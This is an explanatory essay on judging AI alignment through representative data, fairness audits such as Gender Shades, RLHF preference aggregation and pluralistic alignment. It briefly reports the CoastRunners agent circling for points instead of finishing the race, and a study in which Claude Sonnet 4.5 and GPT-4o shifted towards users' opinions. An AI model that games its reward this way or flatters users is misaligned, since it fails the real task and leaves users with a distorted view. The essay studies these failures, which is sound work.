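# Representation, fairness and transparency as criteria for aligning AI with human values

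## Why are representation, fairness and transparency used to judge alignment?

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour matches the values or intentions it ought to serve. This is hard to measure directly, so people who judge AI systems tend to ask narrower questions. They often ask whether a system's training data represent people, whether it treats groups fairly, and whether outsiders can see how it works. Researchers, companies and governments were asking versions of all three questions before chatbots came into wide use, and still do.

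### What alignment means

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some papers equate alignment with matching a machine's objective function (the numerical score that its training maximises) to a human's. Others state a broad goal but give little direction for reaching it. McKinlay and colleagues prefer to call alignment an ongoing process in which people and machines express abstract values and apply them in varied settings while managing conflicts between groups. That is a reasonable way to think about building a system, but a test needs something to measure, so when judging a system it helps to treat alignment as a matter of degree at a given time.

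Alignment has a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is getting a system to pursue a given target reliably. In a well-known failure from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the designers knew what they wanted, but they trained an agent to maximise its score, which measured something else. The agent went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

The normative part of alignment is deciding whose values count, and whether a system should follow a person's instructions, intentions or interests when these conflict. A lender's credit model may do exactly what the lender wants while borrowers object to the policy itself, and better engineering will not settle that dispute. Developers still face a normative choice if they train a system to learn values from human behaviour, because they have to choose which people and which behaviour it learns from. People also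 often act in ways they would not defend, so their behaviour can be a poor guide to their values.

### How the systems learn

Much of the early argument about fairness concerned classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as "dog" for a photograph or "high-risk" for a defendant. A developer collects examples and labels each with the right answer. The program starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It predicts a label for every example, a loss function measures how wrong each prediction is, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. After many rounds, the developer tests the classifier on examples not used in training.

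Training minimises average error, so a group that supplies few examples has little effect on the result. Suppose 95 per cent of the examples come from one group and 5 per cent from another, and the classifier errs on 2 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. The overall error rate is only 2.9 per cent, but the classifier is ten times as likely to be wrong about someone in the smaller group. The classifier also learns to predict whatever the labels record, so if they record arrests, it predicts arrests rather than crime.

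Developers first pretrain a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, on a very large body of text broken into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token. The pretrained model can continue a physics textbook or an abusive forum post with equal fluency, and has no consistent way of answering questions.

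A common form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose the better of two answers to the same request. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. The standard version assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer is equally likely to be chosen. If A scores two points higher, people should choose it about 88 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

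Human judgement enters this process through the selection of text, the choice of people who compare answers, and the instructions those people follow. The reward model's score is also a proxy for something harder to measure, so an answer may score well because it flatters the reader. Representation sets requirements for what goes into training, fairness for the decisions or answers that come out, and transparency for how much people can learn about what happens in between.

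### How the three criteria came to stand for alignment

The best-known work to connect the three criteria to alignment is *The Alignment Problem*, a 2020 book by the American writer Brian Christian. It is about how to ensure that AI models "capture our norms and values, understand what we mean or intend" and do what people want (quoted in Grabb, 2024). Christian started full-time work on it in 2016, when two groups were warning about AI. One worried about the long-term safety of very capable systems, a concern Nick Bostrom had argued for in *Superintelligence*. The other studied harms from data-driven decisions already in use, the subject of Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

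In the interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian described a hunch that technical AI safety and research on fairness, accountability and transparency were "part of the same project". In both, people want a machine-learning system to do what they want, whether it is a parole tool with six parameters or a language model with 100 billion. About half of the people he tried the idea on agreed and half disagreed. His impression in 2021 was that opinion had since moved his way. Christian's book groups fairness and transparency with representation instead of accountability. This choice probably suits a book about machine learning, because accountability is mostly a demand on people and institutions, while a researcher can improve a thin dataset.

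The first part of the book, "Prophecy", has a chapter each on representation, fairness and transparency. Shah (2020), an AI safety researcher, summarises the book and lists cases from near its start, including a photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas, face recognition that failed on minorities, the dispute over COMPAS (a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending), and a pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. The second part, "Agency", has chapters on reinforcement, shaping and curiosity, and explains how systems learn to act from rewards and from their own drive to explore. The third, "Normativity", covers imitation, inference and uncertainty, including how a system might learn what people want by watching them and how it should act when it is unsure.

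Shah thought that this final part "delves much more deeply into the alignment problem" than the others. He read the earlier parts as organised partly around capability, or how to get a system to optimise its objective at all, and the last as addressing the harder problem of getting systems to optimise human objectives, which people often cannot state. So even in their most famous presentation, the three criteria cover only the beginning of the alignment problem. A reader who stopped after "Prophecy" would know much more about systems that predict and classify than about systems that pursue goals.

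Fairness and transparency had meanwhile spread through the ethics guidelines that companies, governments and professional bodies began to issue in large numbers after 2016. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, collected 84 of these documents and sorted their contents under eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility appeared in 60 each, privacy in 47, and solidarity in only 6.

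*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) later extended the exercise to 200 documents from 37 countries, and transparency was again the most common principle. Governments asked for it in 89.5 per cent of their documents, while non-governmental organisations most often asked for fairness (88.2 per cent) and companies for reliability (87.5 per cent). The paper also reports two smaller reviews, by Thilo Hagendorff and by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, whose results fit this pattern only loosely.

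| Review | Documents | Transparency | Fairness or justice | Accountability or responsibility | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | 81% | 71% | 56% |
| Hagendorff | 21 | 68% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | 100% | 97% | 97% |

Fairness and transparency do well in every row, but so do accountability and privacy, so the counts don't distinguish the pair. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares six systematic reviews. All six include transparency among their main principles, and five include fairness, though one of the six is weak evidence because its reviewers chose both as categories in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy as the four principles that had made it into legislation.

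Some of the agreement is also only in wording. Jobin and colleagues counted explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure as transparency, and they counted equality, non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility and the right to redress, among others, as fairness. Categories that broad will cover most documents. They also found that the guidelines diverged on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to carry it out.

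Guidelines also defined alignment loosely. Corrêa and colleagues found a separate principle of "human-centeredness" or alignment, which guideline writers often used as a catch-all for anything people value. In one guideline under this heading, the goal was technology that benefits "the people". In another, IBM told designers to align AI with the norms and values of "your user group". A product that benefits its users but harms everyone else can satisfy the second guideline and fail the first. The guidelines also came from a narrow group of people. In the earlier collection, 34 of the 84 documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and in the later one, South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied under 4.5 per cent.

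Representation is not one of the eleven principles in the 2019 review. Guideline writers who asked for diverse training data wanted it as a remedy for bias, and so as a means to fairness. Jobin and colleagues cite the view that transparency is "proethical", a condition that helps or hinders other ethical practices without being an ethical principle in its own right, and suggest this may partly explain its popularity. People can ask to see what a system does even if they disagree about what it should value.

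The World Economic Forum's white paper *AI Value Alignment* (2024) is inconsistent about whether transparency is a value. It recommends "embedding core values such as fairness, transparency and privacy" in AI systems to support alignment. But its introduction separates human values such as justice, privacy and agency from operational attributes such as robustness and transparency, and says that guidelines tend to blend the two. In its credit-scoring example, fairness is the value, non-discrimination is the norm that makes it specific, and the developer must supply diverse training data and bias audits to meet that norm. Transparency matters when users, regulators and auditors need to know what the developer checked.

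On this view, fairness is one of the values a system might serve, representative data is a way to achieve it, and transparency is a way to check whether it has been achieved. The World Economic Forum also lists questions that any alignment effort has to answer, including which values the system should serve, what it means to be aligned with them, and how to notice if the system drifts after release. Representation and transparency presuppose that the values have already been chosen, and fairness is only part of the answer to which values those should be.

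Transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in 2014 but led the field by 2018. Corrêa and colleagues guess that this happened because interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, was already an established research area with some techniques, and people are more comfortable expressing concern about a problem they have some idea how to start on. Later figures on measurement fit this guess reasonably well. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) gathered 791 published measures of AI ethics principles from 257 papers. Fairness accounted for 46.4 per cent of them and transparency for 21.1 per cent, while seven other principles, including dignity and responsibility, shared about a tenth. These figures show where researchers had tools available, but not how many measures exist for alignment or representation, because the review took its principles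 from the 2019 list and so had no heading for either.

### What makes a criterion adequate

To be a good test of alignment, a criterion must be necessary, sufficient (alone or together with others) and correctly specified. A criterion may meet only some of these conditions, even if it is popular and easy to measure.

A criterion is necessary for alignment if every aligned system must meet it. Representation in the data cannot be necessary for every AI system, because software that controls a warehouse's cooling may do exactly what it should without any data about people. It might still be necessary for systems that make decisions about people.

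A criterion is sufficient for alignment if any system that meets it must be aligned. If a credit model could have balanced training data, equal approval rates and published code, yet still steer borrowers in every group equally towards loans they cannot repay, then those three properties together are not sufficient. Each would still be worth checking if it is necessary for alignment, even though meeting it would not prove that a system is aligned.

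Correct specification requires that a measure capture the value behind it. A criterion is mis-specified if a system can score well on the measure while failing the value. For example, a company could meet a disclosure rule by publishing a long technical document from which no reader could learn how the system behaves. Rismani and colleagues argue that many existing measures lack construct validity, meaning that they do not reliably capture the quality they are supposed to assess. The fault may lie entirely with the measure, so fairness could be necessary for alignment even if every fairness statistic in common use measured it badly.

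Judging alignment by representation requires specifying which sense of the word is meant. It can mean presence in data, such as how many photographs in a face-recognition dataset show women with dark skin. It can mean the reflection of views, such as whether a chatbot's answers about immigration match what a given population thinks. Or it can mean depiction, such as whom an image generator draws when a user asks for a doctor. Success in one sense does not ensure success in the others. For example, a model might train on millions of pages by religious conservatives and describe their beliefs accurately when asked, yet give answers that few of them would accept. Christian's chapter starts with presence in data and the awkward fact, which Grabb singles out, that there is by definition proportionately less data about minorities.

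## What makes training data representative, and what does that fix?

An AI system can perform badly for a group even when its training data includes that group. Whether better data would help depends partly on what "representative" means. The European Union's AI Act requires representative data for high-risk systems, which a developer could take to mean data that matches each group's share of the population or data with many examples from every group. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced the word through more than a century of use and found no single definition, though its uses share the idea that one thing can stand for another, as a sample stands for a population.

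### Four meanings of "representative"

A typical case stands for a population because it is close to the average, or to somebody's idea of the average, so whoever picks the case also decides who counts as normal. In 1929 Robert and Helen Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana. They chose the city partly for being "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". But they also wanted a homogeneous, native-born population, which they admitted was unusual in an American industrial city, and they left Black residents out of their results. Newspapers still treated the book as a portrait of the nation.

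In a proportional miniature, each group makes up the same share of the sample as it does of the population. If 12 per cent of people are over 70, then 12 per cent of the sample is over 70. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895 and promised an "approximate miniature" of the population. One critic replied that calculation could not replace the observation of facts.

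Coverage means including some of every relevant group, whatever its share. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) compares it to Noah's Ark and suggests measuring it by entropy, −Σ s log s, where s is each group's share of the dataset. With two groups, an even split scores 0.69, the maximum, and a 99-to-1 split scores 0.06. If the population itself divides 99 to 1, the second dataset matches its proportions exactly but still scores close to the minimum of 0.

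In a 1934 paper, the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling rather than to the sample. He called a method representative if it allowed sound estimates about the population. In the theory that grew from his work, each person must have a known chance of selection, but the chances need not be equal. A survey that draws one rural resident in 10 and one city resident in 100 can count each rural answer as 10 people and each city answer as 100. A single sample may still be lopsided by chance, because the estimates are guaranteed to be right only on average over many samples. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) applies this idea to AI, and defines representative training by how the researcher draws a sample and then splits off the part used for training. Most large datasets could not meet this definition, since nobody knows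 the chance that a given person's photograph or writing will end up in a collection copied from the web.

Dataset builders mostly use "representative" to mean coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. Of these, 61 per cent appealed to coverage, 14 per cent appealed to the miniature, and 9 per cent claimed to be representative without giving a reason. (A paper could do more than one of these.) A reader who knows the term from opinion polls would probably assume it refers to proportions.

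### Why no sample can match on everything

A sample can easily match a population on one variable, but each further variable multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, five age bands, six skin types and 20 regions of ancestry make 1,200 combinations, so a sample of 10,000 people averages about eight per combination. Ten more yes-or-no traits would bring the total above a million, and most combinations would be empty. Matching each variable separately does not ensure that the combinations match. A sample could have the right share of women and the right share of people over 50, yet contain no women over 50.

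Chasalow and Levy illustrate the problem with "The Congress", a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to set up a body to represent all of humanity. One delegate could represent cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards, and the members eventually realise that the only perfect congress is the world itself. Random sampling partly solves this problem because it favours no trait, measured or unmeasured. But a random sample matches the population only approximately, and it still includes few members of small groups.

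Somebody has to choose which variables matter, and it is easy to miss one. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of audits, cites a study in which object-recognition systems were substantially more accurate on household items from high-income homes. A dataset balanced by sex and skin type would not have revealed this gap. There may also be no reliable population figures to match, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative if the population's distribution is unknown.

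### How under-representation causes error

Because training minimises average error, it can leave a small group with a high error rate even when that rate could be reduced. In the earlier example of two groups split 95 to 5, the classifier's error rates were 2 and 20 per cent, or 2.9 per cent overall. Suppose the developer could halve the small group's error to 10 per cent by letting the large group's rise from 2 to 3 per cent. One point of error in the large group adds as much to the average as 19 points in the small one, so the overall error would rise to 3.35 per cent and training would not make the change.

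*Multiaccuracy* (2018) describes a program that labelled faces as male or female with 94.4 per cent accuracy on a standard collection of photographs. It mislabelled 0.7 per cent of the men and 23.1 per cent of the women. Overall accuracy was high despite the errors on women because most of the photographs showed men.

A small group may also supply too few examples for the model to learn from, even if no trade-off with the larger group arises. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's error as approximately

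σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

where n_g is the number of training examples from that group and n is the total number. The first term shrinks as the group's own examples accumulate, and the second shrinks with data from anyone. The last, δ, is error that no amount of data removes. The other symbols are constants that describe how hard the group is to learn and how quickly more data helps.

### Proportional or equal numbers?

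A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population supplies 100 of 10,000 examples in a proportional dataset. In a simple version of the model, a group's error in per cent is 1,000 divided by the number of its own examples. Three ways of dividing the 10,000 examples give the following results.

| Mix | Small-group examples | Small-group error | Large-group error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
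| Proportional | 100 | 10% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Lowest overall error | 913 | 1.10% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| Equal numbers | 5,000 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

With proportional data, the model is about a hundred times as likely to be wrong about someone in the small group as about someone in the large one. Equal numbers remove the gap but double the large group's error, leaving the overall error unchanged. The overall error is lowest when the small group gets about nine times its true share of the data. So over-sampling a minority need not come at everyone else's expense, even though it makes the dataset less proportional. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if groups differ only in size, the mix with the lowest overall error gives every group with a below-average population share at least that share of the data.

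In experiments on five datasets, Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of groups in the training data. Across a wide middle range of mixes, overall error changed little, while the errors of individual groups changed a great deal. Overall error rose sharply only at the extremes, such as when patients aged 55 or over made up less than a fifth of the training images in a skin-lesion dataset. This suggests that a developer can often help the worst-served group without raising overall error much.

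Finding the right mix is harder. Rolf and colleagues tried to forecast the best mix of book reviews from a pilot sample of 2,500 in each of two genres. On average, their forecasts reduced the error for the worse-served genre without raising the overall error. But for the largest new dataset, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82 per cent, depending on which reviews happened to be in the pilot. Giving extra weight to a small group's existing examples is cheaper than collecting more. This helped most when the group was very small, but it helped less than a good mix would have.

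Training a model on equal numbers of people from each group does not guarantee equal accuracy. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes a Pew Research Center study in which every model trained on equal numbers of women and men was still more accurate for one sex than the other. The make-up of the training data is a proxy for how well a system works for each group. An auditor can measure performance directly by reporting errors for each group, but needs test data with enough people from each.

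### Gender Shades and the re-audit

The best-known audit of this kind is Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled a face as male or female. Two existing test collections were 79.6 and 86.2 per cent lighter-skinned, so they built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of their legislators were women and because their skin tones differed widely. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three lighter types and the three darker ones. The programs, tested in April and May 2017, had these error rates:

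| Program | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the faces and at least 61 per cent of each program's errors. Breaking the results down by sex alone or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Face++, for instance, did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group.

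The African photographs tended to be of lower quality, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose pictures were consistent and showed both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Error rates for darker-skinned women there were still between 23.8 and 36.0 per cent.

The audit gave stronger evidence of the gap than of its cause. None of the companies disclosed its training data, and Buolamwini and Gebru thought skin colour might be a proxy for face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in that data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a later analysis that found skin type had a minimal effect on the programs' decisions.

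All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The researchers had not given the companies the test photographs, so the companies could not have trained on them. According to Rolf and colleagues, companies had responded by collecting more data on the groups their systems served badly, which suggests that a shortage of such data was at least part of the cause.

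Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's program misclassified the sex of 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 per cent. *Saving Face* (2020) found notably larger gaps in sex classification at Clarifai than at its competitors, and nobody had publicly audited Clarifai for that task. Companies seem to have fixed the errors that outsiders had measured and publicised.

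### What recent audits find

Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that the leading face-recognition programs had changed in the latest tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but that differences between demographic groups persisted. NIST also tests programs that estimate a person's age, and their rankings shifted with the weight given to each age group (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*). So a buyer who wants the most accurate program first has to decide which age groups accuracy matters most for.

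*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes an ambitious test set built at Sony AI, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). FHIBE has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants gave informed consent, described their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and can withdraw at any time. The median payment to people in the photographs was 12 times the local minimum wage. Collection cost nearly $308,500, and legal work, quality checks and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total is over $70 per published image, excluding researchers' time.

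Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) describes the collection as "demographically balanced", which is true only in a loose sense of coverage. Africa supplies 44.7 per cent of the images and Europe 4.4 per cent, which usefully reverses the usual pattern but is neither proportional to population nor equal. The 1,234 combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone have between one and 1,129 images each, with a median of nine. With nine images, a single mistake changes the error rate by 11 percentage points, so even this dataset provides little information about most of its combinations. When comparing the best- and worst-served groups, Xiang and colleagues used only groups with at least ten people.

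They tested models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or checking whether two pictures show the same person. The models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern varied from model to model. One face detector did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, and another on a group of men of European ancestry.

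Different test sets also gave opposite results. On FHIBE, models were better at detecting people with darker skin, while on FACET, an older test set, they were better at detecting people with lighter skin. Xiang and colleagues traced much of this discrepancy to how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE images that showed most of the body, they found no significant difference by skin tone for the model they examined. An auditor who used only one test set could have reported a bias in either direction, depending on the set, and might have recommended collecting more data for the wrong group.

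### What better sampling cannot repair

More data helps only if the labels are right. Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 of every 1,000 people have a disease, and that doctors diagnose 90 of them in the first group and 60 in the second. A model trained on the diagnoses learns a rate of 9 per cent for the first group and 6 per cent for the second. With ten times as many records, it would learn the same wrong rates more precisely. Testing the model against the same diagnoses would not expose the problem, because repeating a doctor's mistake would count as correct. Rolf and colleagues state that their results assume a well-specified task and meaningful measurements for every group.

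Accurate labels do not help if they record the wrong thing, as when a US health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Adding more patients to the training data would have made it better at predicting costs.

Past discrimination raises a harder problem, because the data may be accurate and the target well chosen. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. The insurers cited the 1870 census and other figures showing higher death rates among Black Americans. This was unsurprising so soon after slavery, but the insurers argued that the rates would never change. Campaigners won laws against the practice in several northern states from 1884. They argued that data from the era of slavery could not represent a free future, and that equal treatment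 was a right regardless of death rates.

The first argument is about representation, and newer data could settle it. The second is about which values an insurer should serve, and even a perfect sample of policyholders would not have settled that. Representative data therefore cannot be sufficient for alignment in a case like this.

### When inclusion itself harms

Some critics also object to making datasets more representative, because being in a dataset gives people no control over its use and more accurate data can make a harmful system more effective. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation which found that US police face-recognition networks included at least 117 million people, and that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped by police and searched for in these networks. A group can therefore be under-represented in the data developers use to test a system but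 over-represented among the people police use it on. Adding more faces from that group might reduce false matches, but it would also make its members easier to track. Chasalow and Levy note that a 2019 workshop on these concerns was titled "Please Don't Include Us".

Leaving people out of the training data does not stop anyone from using the system on them. The errors remain, and they harm innocent people whom the police wrongly match. Leaving people out also makes the errors harder to find. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* says that the lack of ethically collected data has pushed some developers towards "ethics nihilism", in which they do not check for bias.

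This reply is persuasive for a skin-cancer detector, which patients want to work for them. It is weaker for police surveillance, where people may object to accurate matches as much as to false ones, and improving the data does not settle whether the police should have the system at all.

Testing a system also takes far fewer images than training one, so developers can look for errors without collecting huge numbers of faces. FHIBE shows that they can collect test images with consent. But at its average collection cost of $10.75 an image, a training set of a million images would cost over $10 million, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has an affordable way to collect such data at the scale needed for training. Sometimes a developer can fix an error without more data from the affected group. Three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns,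 and Xiang and colleagues traced the gap to the greater variety in these people's hairstyles. They suggest making such models robust to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more of these people's faces.

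## If people's views are in the data, does the model represent their values?

A chatbot can learn from text by millions of people and still give answers that many of them would reject. Views can be lost during pretraining. They can also be lost later, when a much smaller group of people compares the model's answers, or when the developer combines that group's choices into one score. A developer who knows whose writing is in the data therefore still doesn't know whose values the model's answers will reflect.

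### Who writes the text and who rates the answers

Pretraining tends to preserve the spread of views in the training text. If 70 per cent of the people who answer some question online say yes and 30 per cent say no, a model gets its lowest average loss by giving the two answers roughly those probabilities. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues on these grounds that pretraining may teach a model the spread of opinion among internet users. But pretraining weights views by how much text expresses them, so someone who posts a thousand comments has a thousand times the weight of someone who posts one, and people who never post have none.

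Pretrained models seem to learn a good deal about what different groups think. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) drew out a country's views without using its survey answers, by having a pretrained model guess how the country would answer a set of questions and keeping the guesses that best predicted one another. They then gave these guesses to a chat model as examples and asked it new questions about the same country. The chat model picked the country's most common answer 71.7 per cent of the time, about the same as when the examples were real survey answers (71.2 per cent).

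The method improved results a lot for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made results worse for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues think it works least well for groups whose writing is sparse or unrepresentative in the pretraining data. So coverage in the text matters, at least for what a model can reproduce on request.

Post-training gives much more influence to the people who compare answers. PRISM, one of the most diverse public datasets of such comparisons, covers 75 countries. But according to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), more than 40 per cent of PRISM's participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom. Nine participants came from India and one from Brazil.

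The choice of raters measurably affects the ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts. Each person scored five answers on five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same answer for the same quality disagreed in 85.3 per cent of cases. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did.

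Ali and colleagues then trained copies of seven models on ratings from one group at a time. Training on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than training on men's, and training on liberals' ratings produced more emotionally aware answers than training on conservatives'. The differences were consistent across models but small, at about 3 to 5 percentage points.

### Three ways to represent many views

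If people disagree, it isn't obvious what a model should do to represent them. Sorensen and colleagues define three possibilities:

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully takes on a particular perspective when a user or developer asks for it.
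- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a stated population does.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a city's plan for car-free streets. Suppose half the residents want many more, 30 per cent want more with exemptions, and 20 per cent want no change. An Overton-pluralistic model would describe all three positions. A steerable model could, if asked, argue from the priorities of people with limited mobility. A distributional model would support the three positions 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time.

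Each of these aims requires the developer to make a value judgement. For Overton pluralism, the developer has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a broad definition presents fringe views as comparable to well-supported ones. For steerable pluralism, the developer has to decide which perspectives to allow, and the model may offer a stereotype of a group instead of its members' actual views. For distributional pluralism, the developer has to choose a population to match. The model then repeats harmful opinions as often as that population holds them, and it remains an open question whether a model should copy existing values at all.

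Distributional pluralism suits a researcher simulating a survey. It is less useful to someone seeking advice, because they ask once and get one answer drawn from the distribution of views.

A model can match a population's overall views perfectly and still be seriously wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second favour some option. A model that swaps the groups predicts 20 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second. The overall figure is 50 per cent in both cases, so a test on the whole population would show no error.

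A model can also omit a whole viewpoint even when its measured error is small. A common measure of error is total variation distance, ½ Σ |P − Q|, where P and Q are the shares that the people and the model give to each answer. If a group splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent over three answers and the model predicts 70, 30 and 0, the distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose.

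Researchers have studied the three forms unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics and found 29 that specified both a form of pluralism and a real group of people to measure it against. None of the 29 tested Overton pluralism for a particular country or subgroup. A model could therefore present only the views that Americans in general consider reasonable, leaving out views that are ordinary elsewhere, and existing tests might not catch it.

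### When a fair vote picks the worse answer

Suppose a developer recruits a panel that represents the population perfectly. The panel compares two answers, A and B, each with a value to each person on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Value to 60% of the panel | Value to 40% of the panel | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |

Sixty percent of people prefer answer A to answer B but would get nearly as much from B, while the other 40 percent would get nothing from A. But the developer asks only which answer each person prefers, so A wins by 60 to 40.

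The developer then fits a reward model to these votes. The standard formula predicts that people choose A 60 per cent of the time when A's score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than B's.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to earn a high score, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model. The optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If A and B start out equally likely, the odds of A become 1.5^(1/β). The table compares two settings of β with two other ways of answering.

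| How the model answers | How often A appears | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the votes, β = 1 | 60% | 0.74 |
| Trained on the votes, β = 0.1 | 98% | 0.61 |
| Always gives B | 0% | 0.94 |
| Gives each person their favourite | 60% | 1.00 |

At β = 1, the model is distributionally pluralistic, because it gives each answer exactly as often as people prefer it. It still serves people much worse than a model that always gives B. At β = 0.1, a realistic setting that Agarwal and colleagues used in their own training, a 60–40 split of opinion becomes near-unanimity in the model's answers. Better sampling would fix neither problem, since the panel was already perfectly representative. Representative raters are therefore not enough to make a model serve the people they represent.

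The last row describes ideal steerable pluralism, which works well for a choice between two styles of explanation. But on a contested political or moral question, giving people the answer they like best may amount to flattery. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that all three forms of pluralism concern a model's answers taken together, while each user sees only one conversation.

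RLHF tends to reward agreement, so a model may agree with whoever is talking to it. Its answers across all users could then closely match the spread of opinion, even though no user would hear an opposing view. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested questions, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that both models shifted towards the user's opinion, seldom for a principled reason.

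### What the theorems add

The vote between A and B goes wrong because it records what people prefer but not how strongly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of "hidden context", which is information that affects people's choices but that the reward model never receives. The rater's identity is a common example. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Training on these users' feedback makes the chatbot give less information about the grants. Most users benefit slightly, but the change badly harms poorer students, who rely on this information to work out how to pay for college.

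Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other answers. This amounts to a majority vote when there are only two answers, but with three or more, the winner can depend on which other answers the developer included.

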